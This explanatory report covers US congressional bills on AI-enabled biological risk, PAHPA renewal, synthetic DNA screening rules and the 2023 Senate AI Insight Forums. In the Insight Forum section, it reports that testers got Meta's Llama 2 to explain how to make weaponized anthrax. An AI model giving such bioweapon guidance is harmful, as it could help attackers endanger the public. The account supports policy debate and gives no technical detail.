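The public evidence in 2023 was thin, and much of what Amodei, Alstott and Inglesby relied on was private or unfinished. An assessment by ASPR could have combined such findings with classified intelligence, since ASPR's existing duty involved working with the intelligence agencies. Unlike outside researchers, officials with security clearances could also have checked Alstott's claim about classified close calls.

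Studying the risks first would have taken up officials' time but placed no burden on companies or scientists. Little would have been lost if the danger proved small, whereas a licensing system based on a mistaken forecast could have delayed useful products for years. Even members of Congress who distrusted regulation could support a study, and the sponsors came from both parties in both chambers.

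Supporters still saw a need for rules alongside the study. In a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security statement that also endorsed mandatory DNA screening, Inglesby called the risk assessment bill "a crucial step toward identifying and addressing major new risks". Senator Edward Markey's office quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists calling it "a critical investment in our future safety and security", though the bill provided no money.

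The argument for the strategy bill depends less on what a study of AI would find, because many preparedness measures help in any outbreak. But that reasoning also supports a general pandemic plan, which the government already had in the National Health Security Strategy. A separate AI strategy was worth having only if it covered problems a general plan would miss, such as pathogens designed to resist existing drugs.

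### Reasons to doubt that a study was enough

ASPR would have had trouble getting the evidence it needed. Neither bill would have let it demand a company's test results, a chance to examine a model before release, or the kind of access that Anthropic had given its own testers. Companies might have cooperated voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it briefed officials, but they would have decided what to share. ASPR could have downloaded and tested open-weight models without permission, so its findings might have been most reliable for models that were not the most capable.

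ASPR also could have done little about a dangerous model once it found one. The bill directed it to implement "initiatives", but this gave it no power to block a release or order a company to add safeguards. ASPR could have warned the White House and Congress, which would then have needed to find or create the authority to act. The mandatory tests and audits that Inglesby proposed that November would at least have given an agency a formal role in checking models.

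ASPR was also an odd choice for judging AI models. Federal law directs it to draw on experience in emergency preparedness, biodefense, medical countermeasures and "other relevant topics". The provision requiring it to assess threats lists several partner agencies but not the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, although ASPR may consult other relevant officials. In December 2025, Pannu recommended that Congress give resources and authority over biological models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The testimony concerned biological AI in general, but its recommendation would have put a technical agency in charge of work that S. 2399 gave to a health agency.

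The choice between agencies is hard because a specialist in AI may not know which answers about a virus are dangerous. A joint assessment would have made more sense than giving the whole job to either agency. The objection applies much less to the strategy bill, since HHS already plans for health emergencies.

The bills also risked delaying further legislation. If Congress had passed S. 2346 at the end of 2023, HHS's strategy would have been due in late June 2024, leaving members about six months to turn it into legislation before the 118th Congress ended. If Congress had passed it on the last day of that Congress, the strategy would have been due in early July 2025, about three weeks before the start of Amodei's two-to-three-year window, and any law based on it would have come later. A member who took his forecast seriously therefore had reason to pursue rules and research at the same time,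 as he had recommended.

Neither bill required Congress to wait for the study's results before acting, and Eshoo and Markey were sponsoring the DNA screening bill that same week, so delay is a poor objection. A stronger criticism is that the bills would have produced weak evidence. A deadline, a required comparison with ordinary internet search and a right to see developers' test results would have helped a great deal. The first two would have required nothing of companies, but the third would have placed a duty on them and might have reduced support for the bills.

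In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described considerable uncertainty about AI's biosecurity risks. It noted that AI might increase a person's knowledge or skills, but that biological designs produced by AI might not work. It left members of Congress to consider whether existing policies were sufficient or whether they needed new ones.

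## The pandemic preparedness bill that carried the AI provisions and did not pass

Markey and Budd's standalone bills stalled, but in July 2023 a Senate committee approved S. 2333, a long bill to renew PAHPA that included an AI study. Section 407 called for outside scientists to conduct the study, instead of the assessment that the two senators wanted from ASPR. S. 2333 never came to a vote on the Senate floor, and members of Congress were still trying to renew PAHPA in late 2026.

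### What PAHPA pays for

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in 2006, after assessments had generally found state and local health departments unprepared to detect and respond quickly to deadly outbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law gave HHS the lead in public health emergencies and created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR), according to ASPR's *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). It also supports the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of emergency medicines and supplies, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds the development of drugs, vaccines and tests for emergencies. GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health technologies, credits BARDA with advancing at least 127 COVID-19 products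 and six approved products for Ebola and related viruses.

Much of the money in the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (S. 2333, 2023) would have gone to the states. As introduced, the bill would have raised the authorized amount for the main preparedness grants from $685 million to $735 million a year through fiscal year 2028. Hospitals, emergency medical services and health departments in every state therefore had a reason to want it passed. Few AI bills gave so many groups a reason to support them.

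Congress had also added new material to PAHPA when it renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, both times in response to recent health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Many of the law's provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2023, so the committees had to write a renewal that summer, just as Congress was starting to discuss AI and biological weapons. Markey and Budd's committee, HELP, wrote the Senate's version.

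Congress could miss the deadline and still fund PAHPA's programs. It had been almost nine months late the previous time. The 2019 renewal authorized money from fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018, but the President did not sign it until 24 June 2019, according to AAMC's *President Signs PAHPA Reauthorization*. However, some of PAHPA's provisions grant legal powers, and those with an end date lapse if Congress does not renew them. S. 2333 would have moved the end date of one such power, a governor's ability to ask to reassign federally funded health workers during an emergency, from 2023 to 2028.

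The 2023 renewal was also the first since COVID-19. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, wrote before the deadline that the pandemic had brought the law under closer scrutiny. Senators added sections on testing wastewater for pathogens, the long-term effects of COVID-19, and an assessment of governments' policies against it. The bill's broad scope made room for AI provisions, but each addition gave members another thing to disagree about.

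### How the study entered the bill

Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced S. 2333 on 18 July 2023 with Mitt Romney, HELP Committee chair Bernie Sanders of Vermont, and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the committee's senior Republican. Markey and Budd introduced their own bills that week.

Section 407 was already in S. 2333 when Casey introduced the bill. It also appears in an earlier draft of the Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act*, which the committee posted before the bill had a number. The committee therefore did not rewrite Markey's bill at the markup. Someone replaced ASPR with outside scientists before either bill was introduced.

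The two texts still probably share an origin. Both refer to "technical advancements in artificial intelligence" and single out open-source models and LLMs. Section 407 also takes from the strategy bill the idea of identifying which agencies are responsible for the problem and where the gaps are, but it omits the strategy itself.

### What section 407 would have required

The section fills just over two pages of the committee's 107-page draft. It sets out three steps:

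1. Within 45 days of enactment, the Secretary of HHS would "seek to enter into a contract" with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit institution that advises the government on science.
2. Within two years of the contract, the Academies would report to the HELP Committee and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.
3. Within a year of that report, HHS would tell the same committees what it had done to reduce and monitor the risks.

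The Academies would have had to study any weakness in the country's health security that might result from "the current or prospective use or misuse" of AI. They would have assessed how AI might help develop or enhance CBRN threats and how it might help protect against them. They would then have described what HHS and other agencies could do about these risks, what those agencies were already doing, and what was missing, and recommended improvements.

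This is broader than Markey's bill, which covered only biological and chemical weapons and did not address protection. AI's contribution to defense matters to the overall judgment because a tool that helps an attacker design a virus may also help a company design a vaccine. The review of agencies would have addressed a complaint Alstott made two months later, that no agency clearly had the job of stopping a dangerous AI system.

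Section 407 also has some of the faults of the bills it replaced. It doesn't define AI, mention biological design tools or require anyone to measure uplift. The Academies could have done all of this, but they could also have met every requirement with a survey of published opinion.

### What the change gained

Section 407's biggest improvement over Markey's bill was that it would have guaranteed Congress an answer. It would have required a separate report by a fixed deadline, followed by an account from the responsible department. If nothing arrived, a committee chair could have called the Secretary to a hearing to explain why.

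The Academies were also better suited to the technical work because they bring together specialists for each study. Virologists and AI researchers could have sat on the same panel, so Congress would not have had to choose between a health agency and a technical one. An outside panel also has less reason than a government office to conclude that the office needs a bigger role.

Independence mattered in 2023 because much of the testimony came from people with a stake in the answer or relied on work that nobody else could examine. If a panel had published its reasoning, skeptics and believers in Congress could have argued from the same evidence.

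### What it lost

The study would have been slow. The dates below assume that HHS signed a contract on the last day of the 45-day period and that everyone else used their full time.

| Date of enactment | Contract | Academies' report | HHS report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2023, the day PAHPA expired | 14 November 2023 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| 31 December 2024 | 14 February 2025 | February 2027 | February 2028 |

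Amodei's estimate of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. Even if Congress had renewed PAHPA on time, the Academies could have reported in November 2025, four months into that period, and HHS in November 2026, four months after it ended. By November 2025, a panel that had begun work two years earlier would have had to discard much of what it had learned about the models of 2023. Congress could have asked for a short interim report after six months, or for yearly updates, but section 407 provides for neither.

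The contract might also have come later than the table assumes. The Secretary had 45 days to seek a contract, but the study's two years began only when it was signed. Section 308 of the same draft contains another National Academies study, on prizes for drug development. Its two years run from enactment, so a delay in the contract would not have moved its deadline. Section 308 also requires at least two public listening sessions and authorizes $3 million, whereas section 407 authorizes no money, so HHS would have had to find it elsewhere in its budget.

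Section 407 does not mention classified information or give the Academies any right to see it, so an assessment by ASPR could have drawn on intelligence more easily. The section also gives the Academies no right to AI companies' test results. A panel relying on published research and voluntary briefings would have had trouble checking the claims that most needed checking, such as Anthropic's findings or Alstott's claims about classified close calls.

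Markey's bill also told an agency to act, though vaguely, whereas Section 407 would have required HHS to report "actions taken" without requiring it to take any. The HHS report would also have been narrower than the study, covering only the *misuse* of AI. If the Academies had warned about scientists accidentally designing something dangerous with AI, HHS could have left this out of its report.

The choice of committees limited how Congress might have acted on the report. Energy and Commerce handles technology as well as health, but HELP has little authority over AI companies. The Judiciary subcommittee where Blumenthal was working on licenses for AI developers would not have received the report directly. If the Academies had found that only rules for developers would help, senators on other committees would have had to take up the finding.

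Section 407 was probably the better design for members who only wanted better evidence, provided that HHS funded it promptly. But it was close to useless as a basis for new rules for anyone who believed Amodei's dates.

### The sections around it

Section 407, the last of seven sections in the title "Strengthening Biosecurity", was the only one about AI. But other sections could have affected what someone could do with AI. Section 405, for instance, dealt with guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

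Section 401 came closer to the worry that Allen would raise that September, about designed pathogens that are on no federal list. The committee's draft would have stretched the list of controlled germs and toxins, known as select agents, to cover four kinds of relatives and imitations:

- an agent that contains genes for a virulence factor, meaning a feature that helps it cause disease, from a listed agent
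- an agent whose virulence genes closely match those of a listed agent
- a synthetic agent with the virulence or toxicity of a listed agent
- genetic material that codes for part of what makes a listed agent dangerous

HHS could have exempted anything that did not meet the usual criteria for listing. The rule on synthetic agents matters most for AI because it depends on what an agent does rather than on its sequence, so it could have covered a design that a sequence check would miss. Enforcing it would have been hard, though, since nobody knows how virulent a new agent is until someone has made and tested it. The rule also might not have covered a pathogen that caused disease in a way no listed agent does.

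Section 402 would have given laboratories an anonymous way to report accidents and near misses, and barred authorities from using the reports to punish anyone. Dewey Murdick later asked for incident reporting for AI, where fear of punishment could also keep companies from reporting. Section 403 would have directed a federal advisory board to propose a single framework for overseeing risky biological research, possibly including research without federal funding. The board would have had up to four years, longer than the bill allowed for the AI study.

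### Seventeen votes in the Senate and a split House

The HELP Committee approved S. 2333 by 17 votes to 3 on 20 July 2023, five days before Amodei testified, so his forecast cannot explain why the bill included the AI study. Sanders reported the bill to the full Senate on 6 September, and it went on the calendar 24 days before PAHPA expired.

Senate leaders never brought the bill to the floor, although a vote of 17 to 3 is strong support for a large health bill. Any of the three senators who had voted no could have blocked unanimous consent, and the Senate would then have had to spend days of floor time on a bill that the House had not agreed to.

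The House Energy and Commerce Committee divided the renewal between two bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421, and approved both on 19 July with only Republican support. The Senate's renewal bill, by contrast, had broad support. Eshoo and Crenshaw had introduced the House companion to Markey's bill only the day before the committee vote, too late for the markup if they hoped to attach it to the renewal.

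### What the two sides disagreed about

Drug shortages were the main reason for the split. Democrats on the House committee wanted the renewal to address them, while Republicans wanted to handle them separately. The Senate bill devoted a title to the subject. It would have required drug makers to notify the government, normally within ten business days, when rising demand or a foreign export restriction was likely to leave them short of a critical drug. They would also have had to report where their active ingredients came from and how much each supplier provided.

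Both sides had reasonable arguments. A stockpile is less useful if hospitals run out of ordinary antibiotics in an emergency, so a preparedness law should address drug shortages. But shortages also happen all the time without an emergency, often for commercial reasons, and new reporting duties affect a large industry that would want a say. A bill limited to renewing the expiring programs would have been less contentious.

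Funding was also in dispute. Besides the $50 million increase in state preparedness grants, the committee's draft raised the yearly amount for the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, from $57.4 million to $65.9 million. It also raised trauma care funding from $24 million to $39 million and authorized $52 million a year for at least a dozen regional laboratories. For the program that helps states build their own stockpiles, it replaced a fixed sum with "such sums as may be necessary", which sets no ceiling. The draft authorized this spending without appropriating the money, but members who wanted a smaller budget still had reason to resist it.

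The third quarrel was over drug prices, a longstanding concern of Sanders. The section 308 study shows how far apart the two sides were. It would have examined whether government prizes for successful new drugs could gradually replace the patents that let companies charge high prices. Drug companies depend on those patents, and BARDA depends on drug companies to make its emergency products, so including even a study of the idea in this bill was sensitive.

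None of these disputes involved AI. The wording of section 407 is the same in the committee's early draft and in the version Sanders filed in September, although the committee made small edits to the gene synthesis section two sections earlier. Section 407 contained little to object to, since it had no stated cost and placed no requirements on AI companies. Any opponents had no need to defeat it, because the fight over drugs was already holding up the bill.

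### After the deadline

PAHPA's provisions expired on 30 September 2023. On 14 November, more than 100 organizations asked congressional leaders to renew the law for five years, according to the American Hospital Association, which was one of them. They argued that the country had to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate threats. The House had just passed a stopgap spending bill that would extend PAHPA until 19 January.

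Extensions like this one suited Congress because they kept existing programs going without reopening the argument about what to add, but they did nothing for the AI study. Several sections of the committee's draft do little more than replace the year 2023 with 2028, and a stopgap can do the same with an earlier year. A new provision such as section 407 has no existing date to extend. Each extension also took away some of the pressure to finish the full renewal, the only part of the process that could have helped the study.

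A year-end spending package in December 2024 reportedly included a full renewal, but Congress removed the renewal before enacting the package. If negotiators had kept the AI study in the renewal, it was lost with it. S. 2333 lapsed on 3 January 2025.

The next Congress went back to extensions, passing a law in 2025 that kept several PAHPA provisions in effect until 30 September of that year, as the Congressional Research Service reported in August. Representatives Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then began work on a new renewal by asking outside groups what it should contain. Groups sent replies in February 2026.

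The replies show that many priorities were competing for space in the bill. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) wanted Congress to formally authorize national wastewater monitoring, revive an advisory council on resistant bacteria, and include a separate bill on new antibiotics. It also asked for a streamlined national approach to biosecurity, which could include AI. GHTC urged the sponsors to work with both parties and both chambers, because earlier attempts had failed without agreement between them.

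Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on 24 November 2026, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). The new title keeps the old initials but drops the word "pandemic". The sponsors presented the bill as preparation for natural disasters, CBRN threats and "other emerging health threats". Trahan mentioned measles and flu, while Dunn mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither mentioned AI in those remarks, although the HELP Committee had approved a study of it more than three years earlier. The sponsors introduced the bill 40 days before the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027, when it would lapse unless both chambers had passed it.

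## Bills to screen orders for synthetic DNA

Section 405 of the pandemic bill concerned companies that make DNA to order. An attacker might need one of these companies to turn an AI-generated design into physical material. Members' bills on these companies ranged from voluntary guidance to mandatory screening with damages of up to $750,000. By November 2026, only one of the bills discussed here had passed either chamber, and it would not impose any requirements on the companies.

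### How screening works, and its limits

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it. A supplier that screens orders checks both the sequence requested and the customer, then fills, delays or rejects the order. If the supplier keeps records, investigators can later trace a suspicious purchase and auditors can see whether it made these checks.

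The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) still described screening as voluntary in April 2025. Many of the largest suppliers screened orders anyway, but others did not. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites recent tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of federally controlled viruses without asking the buyer any questions.

Screening has limits even when every supplier does it. Sequence checks work best against known threats, and a customer with good credentials can still have bad intentions. A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the spot, does not need to order it from a supplier. ChinaTalk points out that a system can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker gets through. No safeguard on an AI model stops every competent attacker either,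 and imperfect screening still adds another chance to catch one.

### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

The strictest of the 2023 proposals was the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Eshoo introduced in the House on 18 July and Markey introduced in the Senate the next day. It does not mention AI. It would have expanded the law under which HHS controls dangerous pathogens, and HHS would have had to write rules with three main parts:

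- Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, would have to screen for misuse.
- HHS would verify that they did so, at least provisionally, and could charge fees to pay for enforcement.
- Federal agencies, and anyone receiving federal funds, could buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from verified companies.

The purchasing rule would have applied to any organization with federal funding, not just to the funded project, so a university with a single federal grant would have had to follow it for all its orders. A supplier that refused to screen would have lost those customers, which might have been a stronger deterrent than a fine.

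The bill left most of the substance to HHS, which would first have assessed different screening methods and looked for ones whose benefits exceeded their costs. The bill does not mention customer checks or record-keeping, though HHS could have required both. It also sets no minimum length for the DNA that suppliers would have to screen. Instead, it would have covered any product long enough for "an unambiguous analysis" of its potential misuse. Alstott later suggested 50 base pairs as an example of a minimum. The bill's definition could have kept up with better screening tools, but suppliers might have argued for years over what counts as unambiguous.

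The bill set no deadline for HHS to issue the rules, only a deadline of 1 January 2026 for a report on how federal agencies were complying. The one new penalty it named, the loss of federal research funding, applied to violations of the clause on fees, though the sponsors almost certainly meant the clause on purchases. A committee could easily have fixed this at a markup, but neither version got one. The Senate bill went no further than the HELP Committee, and ProPublica's record of H.R. 4702 ends on 21 July 2023 with its referral to the House Subcommittee on Health.

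### Guidance instead of a rule

Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd introduced a milder bill, the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (S. 2356), on 18 July 2023. It would have given HHS one year to update its existing guidance for DNA suppliers, but they would not have had to follow it. The bill is more specific than Markey and Eshoo's about what good screening involves. The guidance would have covered checks on sequences and customers, safeguards built into synthesis machines, and machine-readable records. HHS would also have maintained a list of sequences of concern, surveyed the domestic industry and helped suppliers that asked.

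S. 2356 was the version that went into the pandemic bill. The opening of section 405 in the U.S. Senate's July 2023 draft matches it word for word. When the HELP Committee approved the pandemic bill, the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) said that the section drew from his and Eshoo's bill. The section covered the same subject as their bill but had no mandatory screening, verification or purchasing rule.

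Guidance was easier to agree on because it cost suppliers nothing and HHS needed no inspectors to enforce it. It could also have helped companies that wanted to screen but did not know how. However, HHS already had guidance, and suppliers that had ignored it had little reason to follow a new version. Section 405 failed along with S. 2333, and BillTrack50 (2023) lists no action on S. 2356 after it was introduced and referred to HELP on the same day.

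President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tied federal research money to screening. In *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley, Markey welcomed the order for advancing measures from his bill and promised to keep working to pass the bill. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) later gave a good reason to have a law as well as an order, warning that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the incentive to invest in screening.

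### Standards from an agency that does not regulate

The bill that has advanced furthest would give the work to NIST, the federal measurement agency. Representatives Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced the first version, *H.R. 9194* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 30 July 2024. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September, according to BillTrack50 (2024), but it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended.

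Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced it with McCormick in April 2025 as H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. The committee approved it the next day but took almost 15 months to file its report. The House passed it on 20 July 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It still needed Senate approval.

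The bill would have NIST research how to screen orders well, including by testing how accurate the tools are, securing the databases of dangerous sequences, and working out how a supplier can prove that its system works. NIST would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, and would report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting. The bill would set aside $5 million a year for five years from money already authorized for NIST. It would also let NIST cover the risks of using AI in the standards it develops for engineering biology.

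Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, told the House that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". He argued that responsible suppliers already screened but lacked common technical standards. This lack matters because an auditor cannot tell whether a supplier screens well without an agreed test. But better standards do little about a supplier that chooses not to screen, which was the gap Markey and Eshoo had tried to close.

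### Mandatory screening returns

Senators Cotton and Klobuchar revived the mandatory approach on 29 January 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741. The bill includes the 90-day review of federal biosecurity oversight described earlier, but its longest section is on DNA. The Department of Commerce would have one year to write rules requiring DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen orders against a federal list and verify their customers. Suppliers would also submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and could reveal patterns that no single company would see.

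The bill covers enforcement in more detail than the 2023 bill. Auditors would check suppliers and test them at random intervals by posing as malicious customers. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, after which the Attorney General could sue. A court could order the supplier to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. As under the 2023 bill, anyone with federal funds could buy only from suppliers that comply. But the Attorney General could sue only over breaches of the screening and customer-check rules, and the bill sets no penalty for a buyer who breaks the purchasing rule.

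S. 3741 also deals more directly with AI-designed DNA. NIST would develop ways to decide whether a novel sequence is dangerous and build prototype models that predict what a sequence does. If these worked, a screener could catch a harmful design that resembled nothing on the list. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years.

| Proposal | Mandatory? | Agency | Enforcement | Last known step |
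|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) | Yes | HHS | Verification, purchasing rule, loss of research funding | In committee, July 2023 |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (2023) | No | HHS | None | In committee, July 2023 |
| Section 405 of S. 2333 (2023) | No | HHS | None | Reported, no floor vote |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (2024, 2025) | No | NIST | None | Passed the House, July 2026 |
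| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (2026) | Yes | Commerce, with NIST | Audits, tests, purchasing rule, lawsuits | Pending, November 2026 |

Moving the job from HHS to Commerce gives it to NIST's parent department, which has less expertise in pathogens, and sends the bills to different committees. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had warned in 2023 against new rules for AI.

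### Who would pay

Large suppliers support a mandate. According to ARI, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has long called for policies that would make competition fairer. A supplier that screens pays for software and for staff to review doubtful orders, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less or deliver sooner. ARI also quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that most companies are good actors but "there are some companies that are not".

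These suppliers would also gain from a mandate, because they already pay for screening and it would add little to their costs while raising their rivals'. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supported S. 3741 partly because many leading American biotech firms already meet such standards. That makes the rules practical, but it also suggests they would burden those firms least. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks and recommends expanding the industry of outside companies that screen for suppliers, which could spare small firms from building their own systems.

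Screening would delay some customers' orders. S. 3741 is meant to limit these delays by letting suppliers offer faster reviews to established institutions and by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. An established university would probably notice little change, but a new company or an independent researcher might wait longer.

The heads of the leading AI companies also support mandatory screening. ChinaTalk reports that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the United States to require it. Their support helps the bill's sponsors, but it is easy for them to give, because DNA suppliers would do the screening and AI developers would have no new duties.

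### Suppliers abroad

China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so an American rule would leave out many of them unless it also covered imports. The main bills cover imports. Markey and Eshoo's bill covered anyone who made synthetic DNA for delivery to a customer in the United States, and Cotton and Klobuchar's covers anyone who sells it to people there. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, had recommended the same scope in *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024).

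An American court may struggle to collect damages from a company with no US offices or assets. The purchasing rule is easier to enforce, because the government can act against the buyer. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers would adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty. This seems plausible for large exporters but not for a supplier that sells only at home. ChinaTalk therefore recommends including screening in talks between the United States and China.

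Some members of Congress see foreign suppliers as a threat in themselves. In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the directors of the FBI and national intelligence with concerns about the DNA supplier GenScript Biotech (Idaho Business Review, *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA*, 2026). Such concerns could win votes for screening from members who care more about competition with China than about AI.

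### The position in November 2026

The abrupt policy changes that ARI warned about had already begun. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework that would add enforcement. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

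The new policy is stricter. Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a NIST-verified system to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the single letters of DNA or RNA), and must keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

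It still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president can change it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, including those that sell to foreign customers, and to combine S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a House bill introduced and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). The House bill is probably the one that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger (a Texas Republican) and Chrissy Houlahan (a Pennsylvania Democrat) and calls narrower than the Senate's.

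Congress would have to reconcile any new law with the November policy. S. 3741 would replace only the older federal guidelines that are voluntary, so the binding conditions on grant holders might remain. Suppliers could then face two sets of rules. NTI hopes a law will be enacted early in the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027, but both bills will have lapsed by then.

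## What experts told senators in the AI Insight Forums

While the biosecurity bills waited in committee, senators also heard about AI at the nine AI Insight Forums, which had different rules from hearings. Participants argued briefly about biology at the first forum, in September 2023. Specialists discussed it more fully at the eighth, in December, and disagreed about whether chatbots gave an attacker anything new.

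### Listening instead of questioning

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, hosted the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings, in which senators question witnesses, were not enough for the subject, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for agreement "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over the nine sessions, including executives, investors, academics, union leaders and civil society groups.

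The hosts chose the participants and kept reporters out of most of the proceedings. Participants could submit written statements of up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Nobody gave sworn testimony, and the public has to rely on what participants and senators chose to tell reporters about the discussion.

The first forum, on 13 September, drew more than 60 senators, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized it, telling Raw Story that her voters "did not send me here not to ask questions". Josh Hawley refused to attend and compared the event to "a giant cocktail party" for big technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that assesses national AI policies, had objected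 to the closed-door format in June.

Privacy can help people speak frankly about weapons, but senators could already hear secret material in classified briefings that Schumer had arranged that summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. The private format also made conflicts of interest harder to expose. In July, Hawley had questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, and a public transcript records the answers. Readers of the forum statements learn about a participant's investments only if the participant mentions them.

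### An argument about anthrax

Meta had released Llama 2, an open-weight LLM, in July 2023. At the first forum, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, said that engineers had tested the model for him and got it to explain how to make weaponized anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find this out on YouTube. Harris said that YouTube had no such guides, and that the model would give more detail even if it did.

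Two unnamed senators who were present gave this account to a reporter. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticized Meta's LLM in front of Zuckerberg. Maggie Hassan also described the claim at her subcommittee's hearing six days later, without naming Harris.

The two men were arguing about uplift. Zuckerberg's answer was good if such videos existed and were as useful as the chatbot, but nobody at the forum checked that, or whether Llama 2's instructions were correct. Llama 2 was weaker than the best models of the time, which Amodei had called unreliable on the hard steps. Even correct instructions may not be enough, as Aum Shinrikyo found with anthrax.

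Harris had a stronger point about openness, since Meta could not take back Llama 2, but the forum's participants did not pursue it. One senator recalled that the discussion moved straight to the next speaker.

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Seventeen people took part in the eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", on 6 December. According to Miller, the only senators besides the hosts who attended any of it were Tammy Baldwin (D-Wisconsin) and Alex Padilla (D-California). The first hour covered risks and the second remedies. Senator Schumer's office published statements from 15 of the participants in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

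In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could make it easier to create "a deadly novel pathogen". He also asked everyone to stop comparing AI with fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. He then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction.

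Stuart Russell rejected the question of how likely doom was, telling Miller that it was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", since people could still choose what to build. The question was also a poor starting point for discussing biological risk, because a terrorist with a chatbot could kill a great many people without AGI and without ending humanity.

The answers set off a dispute about motives. Russell said that the people who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, used his written statement, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, to accuse large companies of encouraging fear to get rules that would keep out competitors, and nonprofits of doing so to raise money. Both men could be right about some of the people in the room, but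 neither accusation helps establish how much a chatbot can help an attacker.

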